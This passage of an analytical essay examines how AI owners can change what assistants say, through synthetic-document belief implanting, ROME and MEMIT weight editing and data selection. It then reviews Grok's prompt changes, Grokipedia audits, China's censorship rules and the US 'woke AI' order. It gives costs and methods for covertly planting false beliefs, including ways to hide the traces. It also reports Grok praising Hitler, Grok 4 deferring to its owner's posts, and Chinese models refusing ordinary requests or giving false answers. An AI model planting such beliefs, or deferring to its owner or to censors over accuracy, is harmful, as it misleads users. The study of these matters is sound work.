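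Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 invented documents for each claim and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. The invented documents for one claim averaged about 500 tokens each, or 20 million in total, and cost roughly $80 to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model. The false claim usually began to show up in answers with only 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though less plausible claims needed more.

Consistency and a plain statement of the claim mattered more than the source the documents were attributed to. Attributing them to famous people and institutions, to fictional ones or to nobody made no clear difference. Varying the documents had little effect on how the model answered direct questions but a large effect on how it answered indirect ones. A model trained on many rewordings of the same few paragraphs would repeat that cakes bake at 450°F, but it was less likely to use the figure in a calculation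 about something else.

### How deep the change goes

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth to distinguish repetition from something more like learning. They use "belief" to mean a pattern of behaviour and internal activity, and their tests do not depend on whether a model can believe anything in the human sense. They tested 24 false claims in four groups: events after the model's knowledge cutoff, plausible but false events before it, subtle technical errors and flagrant falsehoods.

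Their test of generality checks whether the model uses a claim when the question doesn't mention it. After the cake training, for example, they asked for an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The test of robustness challenges the claim through a hostile debate, a request to find the errors in a text that asserts it, or a warning that recent training included something false. To test internal representation, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to sort statements into true and false, and checked how it classified the implanted claim.

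Synthetic documents did well on all three tests for most claims. In debates, the trained models often defended the false claims and cited supporting details from the invented world. More thinking time did not help correct them either. Qwen3-32B changed position partway through its reasoning in at most about a tenth of cases, and on the more plausible claims it mostly switched from the true version to the false one. Prompting did well on generality but poorly under pressure.

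An ordinary probe classed most of the claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims were introduced through prompting or synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues then built a stricter probe for a smaller Llama model, in which they had implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. This probe detected most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about plausible events before it. A claim about a reform that took effect after the cutoff is the kind the probe missed, because the training data contains nothing to contradict it.

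Flagrant falsehoods held up much less well. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the wrong law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the false law. Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which claims would take hold from the probability that the model assigned to the false answer before this training. That measure explained about 60% of the variation on most of their tests.

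Slocum and colleagues tested models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and found that larger models resisted false claims less than smaller ones or about equally, although larger models have learned more that conflicts with such claims. GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested, took up the claims especially readily. Training models on a description of the technique beforehand did not protect them. A notice at the top of each document saying that its contents were false weakened the effect only for flagrant claims. The newest of these models is from 2025, and Slocum and colleagues warn that later ones could learn to question their training more effectively.

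The training leaves traces. Some models brought up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations, and asking them whether they held any surprising beliefs often exposed the claim. That question probably worked because the invented documents contained many words such as "unexpected". Slocum and colleagues reduced these slips by adding the ordinary web pages to the training and putting a special marker at the start of each invented document, so the model learned to raise the subject mainly after that marker. A careful owner could use both measures.

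### Editing a single fact by formula

Direct editing, also called model editing, changes a model's weights without a new round of training. Its best-known early method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues presented in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They developed it to study where a language model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

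The researchers first located the part of the model to edit. They gave GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity as it produced "Seattle". They then added random noise to the tower's name and ran the sentence again, and the model usually got the answer wrong. Finally, they restored the original activity one piece at a time to see which pieces brought "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 facts, restoring activity in the middle layers had a particularly strong effect when the model processed the last part of the subject's name.

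Each of those layers contains a matrix of weights, W, that takes in one list of numbers, k, and puts out another, Wk. Meng and colleagues treated the matrix as a lookup table. The key k stands for the subject, and the output stands for what the model retrieves about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here k\* is the key for "Space Needle", which Meng and colleagues averaged over several short texts ending with the name. The new value v\* is the output that makes the model produce "Paris". They found it by trial and adjustment, with a penalty for changing the model's general description of what the Space Needle is. C describes how keys in that layer usually vary, estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, and the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is a column containing the scaled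 difference between the new output and the old one. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix in which every row is a multiple of the same row, which is called a rank-one matrix.

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the edit always hits its target. For any other subject, with key k, the output moves by

(v\* − Wk\*) × s, where s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The number s measures how much another subject's key overlaps with the Space Needle's. It is 1 for the Space Needle itself and 0 for a subject with no overlap. If another Seattle landmark had an s of 0.2, it would get a fifth of the push the Space Needle gets, which might or might not be enough to change the model's answer about it.

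An edit took about two seconds on one graphics processor. In tests with thousands of false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one practically every time, and 96.4% of the time when the question was reworded. For neighbouring subjects, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. That claim was in neither the training data nor the edit, and the model generated it as a plausible detail to fit the edited fact.

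ROME changes one fact at a time, and in one direction. An owner who edits what the model says about the Space Needle needs a second edit to change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's most famous landmark.

### From one fact to thousands

ROME's successor was MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed for large batches. It no longer requires every edit to hit its target exactly. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, MEMIT instead minimises the total squared error over the new facts and a sample of the old ones. The change to each matrix is

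Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of the new facts, R holds the differences between the outputs the editor wants and those the old weights produce, and C₀ represents the existing knowledge that the edit should preserve. A larger C₀ protects more of the old knowledge but makes each new fact less likely to be stored. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers instead of making it all in one matrix.

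Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts at once into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The model then gave the inserted answer to 96.7% of the questions, and to 89.7% when the questions were reworded, while its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed. When they applied ROME 10,000 times instead, the model gave the inserted answer to 21.0% of the original questions. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that a batch of that size takes about nine hours on GPT-J, which is slightly over three seconds per fact.

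These scores come from questions that ask for the edited fact directly. On Gao and colleagues' multi-step questions about new officials and chief executives, ROME, MEMIT and a later method called AlphaEdit scored between 3.0% and 4.3% when the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Slocum and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit, turning each invented world into a list of one-sentence edits. It did badly on their tests of belief depth, and making more edits per claim did not reliably help. Ren and colleagues found that when an edited model reasons before it replies, the edit may produce the right next word, but the reasoning often returns to the old fact or includes a made-up explanation to reconcile the two.

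For the waiting-time claim, an edited model might answer "six months" when a user asks about the reform, then give hospital statistics that imply one month. A user who asked only one question would not notice the inconsistency.

### What a thousand edits do to a model

An owner with a long list of changes would probably make them over months, which does more damage to the model than making them in one large batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) showed that, with early methods, edits increasingly disturbed other facts as they accumulated. Researchers now usually judge long runs of edits by four criteria, which *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out. The model should give the new answer, still give it when the question is reworded, leave unrelated answers unchanged, and keep its general abilities.

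Anand's September 2026 study shows why the last criterion matters. Anand made 1,000 edits to each of two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two versions of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. Edit success stayed at 1.00, the maximum, throughout. But on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, scores for three of the five combinations of model and method fell to between 21% and 28%, about what guessing would get. An owner who checked only whether the edits had worked would have missed this drop.

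After 1,000 edits with the gentler version of LoRA, Qwen still scored 62.75% on the general-knowledge test. But in the stress test with competing documents, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%, and after MEMIT it fell to 45.4%. None of the edits concerned facts in that test. Random weight changes of about the same size had almost no effect on a related measure of how well the model weighs evidence, so the damage seems to come from editing in particular. An owner who edits one set of facts could therefore make an assistant that searches the web worse at choosing between sources on unrelated topics.

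Ren and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for this kind of spreading damage. A layer's activity varies along thousands of directions, some of which normally carry a strong signal and some almost none. They measure the effect of an edit along direction k as

R = √n |c| / σ

where c is the change the edit causes in that direction and σ/√n is the usual size of the signal there, calculated from n samples. A change of 0.01 is trivial in a direction where the signal is usually about 10 (R = 0.001) and enormous where it is usually 0.001 (R = 10). In the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that they examined, the strongest direction had a scale at least four million times that of the weakest. If 1,000 edits all pushed the same way, R would grow a thousandfold.

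Ren and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that experiments could refute. Larger values of R were associated with worse results for ROME and MEMIT, but were not significantly associated with AlphaEdit's performance.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) instead attributes the damage to changes in the strongest directions of the weight matrices. Random disturbances there badly harmed a model's general abilities, while disturbances of the same size in the weakest directions did little harm. The team's method, REVIVE, removes from each edit any component that would affect the strongest directions. This leaves changes only in the weaker directions, where Ren and colleagues' theory might predict problems. Ren's team measured the activity in a layer and Zhang's measured the weights that produce it, so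 both could be partly right. Because REVIVE works, Zhang and colleagues' account is so far the better supported as practical guidance.

In one test, after 10,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, almost none of the edits made with MEMIT alone still worked, compared with 83.5% when REVIVE was added. Models edited with REVIVE also kept about 86% of their original performance on a set of language tests, on average, after 10,000 edits. Performance collapsed after 3,000 edits with MEMIT alone and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. Zhang and colleagues still found large gains over the unprotected methods at 20,000 edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that another method got 87% of its edits right after 15,000 changes to Llama 3, and 78% when the prompts were reworded.

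Comparisons between studies are unreliable. AlphaEdit kept about 2% of its edits after 7,000 changes in the *MEMOIR* tests, but over 90% after 10,000 in Zhang and colleagues' tests on the same collection of questions. Ren and colleagues found that AlphaEdit is sensitive to its settings, which may explain some of the gap. REVIVE doesn't prevent edits from affecting neighbouring facts. On one benchmark, Llama 3 favoured the correct answer for 89.7% of neighbouring subjects before editing and 62.2% after 10,000 edits with MEMIT and REVIVE. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the edited model could still assess retrieved documents. Anand found damage to that ability that the usual tests had missed.

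All of these experiments used models that are small by the standards of late 2026. A frontier model might tolerate more edits, and the companies that own such models are best placed to test this.

### Choosing what the model learns from

An owner can change a model most deeply by removing material from its pretraining data. If the developer removes articles about long waiting times, the model has little from which to construct an accurate answer, and no later instruction can bring out what it never learned. The removal can also make other methods more effective, because Slocum and colleagues' finding about plausibility suggests that a false claim is easier to train into a model when the training text contained little against it.

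Selecting training data is a poor way to control what a model says about current politics. The owner has to decide what to leave out before the training run, often many months before the public starts asking about it. Selection also doesn't affect what the model says about events after its knowledge cutoff. Well-known facts appear in so many places that removing every mention would take out huge amounts of useful text and make the model worse at subjects such as history or medicine. Even then, web search can supply the missing pages unless the owner controls that too. Selection works better on obscure subjects, which may be covered by only a few hundred documents.

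### What an owner could rewrite

Emphasis is the easiest to change. One paragraph in a system prompt can make every summary of a minister's record begin with its successes, without any false statement. An owner who controls search results or a filter can make the model omit information nearly as easily. Changing what the model says about a narrow fact takes more work if the change has to hold up when users argue with the model, but $80 worth of invented documents and some computing time may be enough, provided the claim is plausible and the training data contains little about it.

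Most users, however, will not argue with the model. Someone who asks once how much the reform cut waiting times gets the same wrong number whether the owner used a crude prompt or 40,000 documents. Deep methods are worth the effort mainly when the claim has to hold up in long conversations, in professional use, or in products that other companies build on the model.

Making a model tell a coherent false history is much harder. The owner would have to change thousands of connected facts about people, dates, causes and statistics, and keep them consistent with each other and with everything left unchanged. Suppose each false claim has a 95% chance of surviving a challenge, independently of the rest. A user who challenged 20 of them would then expose at least one in about 64% of conversations (1 − 0.95²⁰). Direct editing looks unsuitable for this. When Ren and colleagues tried to edit whole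 events, which involve several people and details, most methods that change the weights did poorly on even a single event and failed almost completely on a series of them.

Synthetic documents are more promising for such an owner, because they describe a whole invented world rather than a list of facts. At Slocum and colleagues' prices, generating the text for 1,000 claims would cost about $80,000, which is trivial for a large developer. But they implanted at most 40 claims in one model, all on unrelated subjects, and they note that their work does not cover large systems of connected beliefs. A false history would also eventually conflict with basic knowledge, and the claims that did so were the ones that failed under questioning. An owner might be able to implant a false history of a minor episode that few people have written about, but probably not of a world war.

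An owner's options also depend on what it controls. A company that rents a model from someone else can write the system prompt, choose the sources and filter the replies. It cannot edit the weights directly, but it may be able to fine-tune the model. Slocum and colleagues implanted their claims in GPT-4.1, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, by training it on invented conversations. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can use every method except choosing the original training data, but their changes affect only the people who use that copy.

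The technical work does not need a large staff. Slocum led the project and ran its main experiments with six co-authors, and Anand wrote the study of 1,000 edits alone. Keeping a change secret inside a large company may be harder than making it. One employee with the right access might be able to alter a system prompt. But changing the weights of a major product would normally involve people who prepare data, run the training and test the result, and any of them might object or tell others.

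Finally, the owner has to get the altered version to its users and keep it there. Older versions still in service will keep giving the old answer, as will any published weights. If the assistant searches the web, its searches will keep adding accurate pages about waiting times to its prompt. A new model trained from scratch will not inherit the change, so the owner has to make it again for each generation or keep the invented documents in the archive used to train all of them.

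## Recorded cases of owners and governments changing the answers

Most public evidence of owners changing an assistant's answers concerns xAI and its model Grok. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, complains publicly about Grok's answers, and the company publishes Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can often match a complaint to a change. Companies that do neither could make similar changes unnoticed, so the Grok cases can't show whether xAI interferes with its model more than its rivals do with theirs.

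### Grok from February to July 2025

About a week after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, users of X found a new line in its system prompt instructing it to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin attributed the line to a former OpenAI employee who had added it without asking anyone and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. He took this as evidence that the system was working. The open prompt did allow users to catch the line, but only after xAI's own procedures had failed to stop it.

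On 14 May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed one employee, as it had for an earlier incident. It said the employee's "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, Newsday reported. The change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised more checks. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to IT-Online.

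In June, Musk openly criticized Grok's answer to a user's question. Grok had said that more political violence had come from the right than the left since 2016, citing data from the Department of Homeland Security, among other sources. Gold reports in *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot* that Musk called this a "major fail" and "objectively false", and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media".

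Within three days, Musk announced that xAI would use the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". The model would add missing information and delete errors, and xAI would then retrain it on the result. According to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025), Musk justified the plan by saying that any model trained on uncorrected data takes in "far too much garbage". He also asked users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, and their suggestions included Holocaust denial. His plan would combine two of the deepest ways to change a model, selecting its training data and training it on generated text. Removing the many errors in web text could improve a model, but somebody has to decide what counts as an error, and Musk announced the plan days after rejecting an answer based partly on government data.

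xAI made a quicker change in early July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, described new instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated. On the night of 7 July, xAI also updated the software behind Grok's account on X. Grok went on to praise Adolf Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". The update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI suspended the chatbot.

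xAI apologised and blamed the update for accidentally restoring old instructions that affected how Grok handled users' posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Musk had earlier said Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* instead connects the posts to the "politically incorrect" instruction, which xAI then withdrew. On 11 July the company told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July it restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

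When users asked Grok 4, which xAI launched that same week, for its view on a contentious subject, it often searched X for Musk's posts first. One user asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and Grok searched only Musk's account. It did not search for his posts when asked for the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

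The published prompt contained no instruction to run these searches. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that as an xAI product it should align itself with the company. xAI added a line requiring answers to come from the model's "independent analysis" and said a fix to the model itself would follow. Willison had already suggested a similar explanation. If this explanation is right, an owner's opinions can influence a model's answers without anyone at the company asking for it.

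### What the new instructions did

In September 2025 the New York Times published a test of how much Grok's answers had changed. Using xAI's paid developer interface, its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They added the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, which let them recreate behaviour that xAI had since replaced on X.

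According to the passage reproduced by FlowingData, Grok's answers under the instructions of 11 July had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

The count alone is weak evidence of a push to the right. "More than half" of 41 could mean that as few as 21 answers moved right, while a third, or about 14, moved left. If each of those 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, at least 21 would have moved right about 16% of the time. The pattern by subject is harder to explain by chance. The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these political instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that the slant came largely from the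 prompt and not from Grok's weights.

Control is clearer in individual answers than in the overall count. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it answered that data suggested more violent incidents on the left, which was much closer to Musk's position. Another user had asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation and got "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", one of his own concerns (WUSF, 2025).

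The difference probably lies in what xAI asked for. An instruction to distrust the media and not to fear political incorrectness contains no position on abortion or taxes. Its effect on each subject depends on everything the model was trained on. The owner can adjust the prompt and check whether it fixes one embarrassing answer, but will have trouble predicting its effect on the other 40.

Musk ran into this limit himself. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt and that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. In February he had advertised Grok 3 as "based", slang for speaking one's mind regardless of other people's opinions, but in early testing it answered controversial questions much as its rivals did, according to Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025). Prompts have these limits,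 but an owner willing to retrain the model could go further.

### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. It resembles the first half of Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge and then train on the result. Unlike private chats, its articles are public, so researchers can compare thousands of them with Wikipedia's.

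*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. Four models, Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek, rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. They rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four rated Grokipedia as less neutral on average, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings.

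The team then matched each politician to experts' ratings of their party. Grokipedia was particularly favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties. It was less favourable to politicians from parties that support gay and transgender equality, while Wikipedia was more favourable to them. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

Using AI models as judges is a weakness. Vlahos and colleagues cite research showing that most leading models lean left, so the judges might see bias more readily in conservative writing. Grok's agreement is only partly reassuring, because some studies find that Grok leans left too. The judges also differed greatly in strictness, with DeepSeek rating 86.9% of articles neutral and Claude 25%. The team did not check any of the ratings against those of human readers.

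*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares biographies of American politicians, 1,162 in February 2026 and 1,614 in November, five days after the midterm elections. Koch and Posztos measured each biography's lean with a program trained to classify political text, rather than asking a chatbot for a verdict. For each sentence, the program estimated the probability that the writer supports conservatives and the probability that the writer supports liberals. The lean is the average difference between the two across the biography.

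In February, Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. The average shift to the right was 0.126 for Republicans and almost zero for Democrats. For example, in describing how Ohio governor Mike DeWine signed a law against abortion, Wikipedia reports the signing plainly, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

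This could be favouritism towards Republicans, but Koch and Posztos tested another explanation, that Grokipedia amplifies whatever ideology a politician has. For 1,022 politicians they had a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They found that

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

Grokipedia's article on a conservative with a score of 0.5 leans about 0.18 further right than Wikipedia's, while its article on a liberal with a score of −0.5 leans about 0.05 further left. Each step from liberal to conservative changes the lean about twice as much on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, and the ratio is similar within each party. If Grokipedia simply favoured Republicans, it would have raised them all by a similar amount, however conservative they were. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice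 of that politician's supporters.

Grokipedia amplifies the differences between politicians and also shifts the spectrum somewhat to the right. A politician exactly in the middle moves right by 0.067, and only those with scores below about −0.3 move left.

To test whether Musk's politics had an effect, Koch and Posztos compared 27 Republicans in races where his political organisation, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where it had spent nothing. The first group's biographies moved right by 0.172 and the second group's by 0.156. The difference of 0.016 could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.039 to 0.072). This is decent evidence that xAI did not give Musk's candidates special treatment. It can't rule out a more general influence, because if Musk's outlook had affected how Grok writes about all conservatives, both groups would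 have benefited.

The classifier also cannot reliably distinguish sentences that take a side from sentences that describe a politician's views, and Koch and Posztos did not test whether other models would write the same biographies. Still, in both audits, Grokipedia's articles on right-wing politicians lean further right than Wikipedia's. The results for liberals are less consistent between the audits, perhaps because one covers many countries and the other only the United States.

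Far fewer people read Grokipedia than Wikipedia, but other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its slant can reach people who have never used an xAI product. Readers have little chance to correct it, since xAI apparently stopped reviewing their proposed edits around April.

### China's content rules

Musk could change only his own company's product, but in 2023 China's government set rules for a whole industry. Article 4 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

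In China, companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a research institute in central Europe. The Cyberspace Administration of China audits compliance, but companies have to work out for themselves which answers to block and how.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The highest refusal rate for any model from outside China was 2.8%.

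Some Chinese models also gave answers that left out the main point or were false. One described how the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. The rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the foreign range, so some of these errors may be ordinary model errors.

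Censorship could also influence the models indirectly, because text that the government has removed from Chinese websites can't be used for training. Pan and Xu checked this by asking the same questions in English. Chinese models refused somewhat less often in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, which shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models, and it was the only one tested in a version released before the rules took effect. These results suggest that the rules made Chinese models refuse more often, but Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove cause and effect.

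In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models identical political requests, changing only whether the setting was China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China, which general caution about politics would not explain. They also refused to help organise people more often than they refused to help express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors removed calls to gather more readily than criticism. The models also refused some ordinary criticism, perhaps because a company risks more by allowing too much than by blocking too much.

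The difference between settings also appeared in open-weight models. A restriction that developers train into the weights stays in every copy, including those run outside China. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of weights from those of filters, so they treat such a restriction as a possibility.

China's government also influences foreign models without giving their developers orders. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* study that found several OpenAI and Anthropic models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. Such media are free and plentiful, so developers collect them along with the rest of the web.

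### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the AI models that federal agencies buy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), argues that Americans will rely on AI to learn and inform themselves, and that building an ideology into a model can make its output less accurate. It gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

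The order requires agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI products but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda.

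Some evidence supports their premise that models lean left. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) reports on a Washington Post analysis in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive topics. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning views 43% of the time, both sides 47%, and never only the right-leaning view. These figures do not show that developers intended the lean, which could come from the training text, or that every left-leaning answer was wrong.

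The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which required them to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for system prompts, descriptions of filters, results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Disclosing those changes could reveal the effects of rules like China's. Agencies are to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

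In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the aim of neutral AI but objects that vendors can test their own models and that agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok adds that the government kept expanding its use of Grok after civil society groups complained that Grok broke the order. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, objected that no vendor can guarantee perfect accuracy because models generate answers by probability, and it asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts.

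The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, moved partway towards that position. Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that its final contract clause calls for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". But the government still reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said this phrase could mean very different things to different people. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued its own contract templates, which Harper (2026) described in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* as adaptable to each purchase.

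The American order is much narrower than China's rules. It covers what the government buys, requires no particular view of any leader or party, and allows a slant if users can see it. Its wording is neutral, but officials decide what counts as ideology, and all of its examples concern left-wing views. At the signing, Trump condemned "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models and encouraged all American companies to reject it, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate government version, in which case the public would get the adjusted answers too.

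### Telling a correction from a manipulation

Musk described the changes he wanted as removing bias, as did the US government in its order, and many developers describe their own changes the same way. Google and Meta apparently tried to correct for a lack of diversity in their training images, and their tools produced Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazis. Anthropic reports a score of 94% for even-handedness on its own test. Meta has said that it wants to remove bias from its models, but experts told Axios that the effort was more about catering to conservatives.

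Owners also change models to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking. Musk presented the July repairs to Grok this way when he said it was "too compliant". Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts were arguably sycophancy towards its owner.

A change to a model's answers isn't manipulative just because the owner made it. Developers fine-tune every assistant, and leaving a model alone would only preserve the biases of its training text. The owner's motives aren't a sufficient test either, since outsiders can rarely verify them and a sincere owner can still be wrong.

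A more practical test is to swap the names and see whether the instruction still works the same way. An instruction to check every health minister's claims against official statistics passes whichever party is in office, but an instruction to ignore sources that criticise the current minister fails. The February line about Musk and Trump also fails, because it protected two named people. Liu and colleagues' experiment is a version of this test, and Chinese models failed it when they responded differently to the same request because it concerned China. OMB's guidance mentions bias tests that apply the same principle by using pairs of politically matched prompts.

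Swapping names doesn't work when the facts favor one side. If one party's claim about waiting times is true and the other's is false, a model that treats them equally will mislead people. Similarly, in the dispute over political violence, fairness to both sides cannot determine which side committed more attacks, and the answer also depends on whether one counts incidents or deaths. An owner who wants to correct such an answer can point to better data or a clearer definition that other people can check. Musk publicly rejected the answer and blamed the media, and xAI then gave Grok a general instruction to distrust the media, which did not improve the evidence.

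The image generators show that a change can also make output inaccurate when nobody meant to deceive. A user who sees a false picture of the American founders can't tell a clumsy correction from propaganda, and is misinformed either way.

The US order relies heavily on disclosure, since it permits a slant that the user can readily see. But disclosure alone doesn't make a slanted answer harmless. Most users will never read a prompt on GitHub, and people who wrote with a biased autocomplete tool moved towards its views even after a warning. Disclosure is useful mainly because it lets other people apply the tests of fairness and accuracy, as X users did within days in February 2025.

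A published prompt also covers only part of what an owner can change. xAI posted the changes to Grok 4's prompt on GitHub, but it launched the model without a system card, the document where developers usually describe how they trained and tested a model. It later published a card that acknowledged political bias but, according to Hickok, gave no meaningful detail about what xAI had done to reduce it.

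## How outsiders can tell that a model has been changed

People outside a company usually can't inspect its model's weights or all of its instructions, but they can ask the model questions. The basic test for a change is to ask two versions the same questions many times and compare how often each answer comes up. A single answer from each version is very weak evidence, because models pick words partly at random. An unchanged model might call a health minister's waiting-time reform a success in one conversation and a disappointment in the next.

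### How many answers a comparison needs

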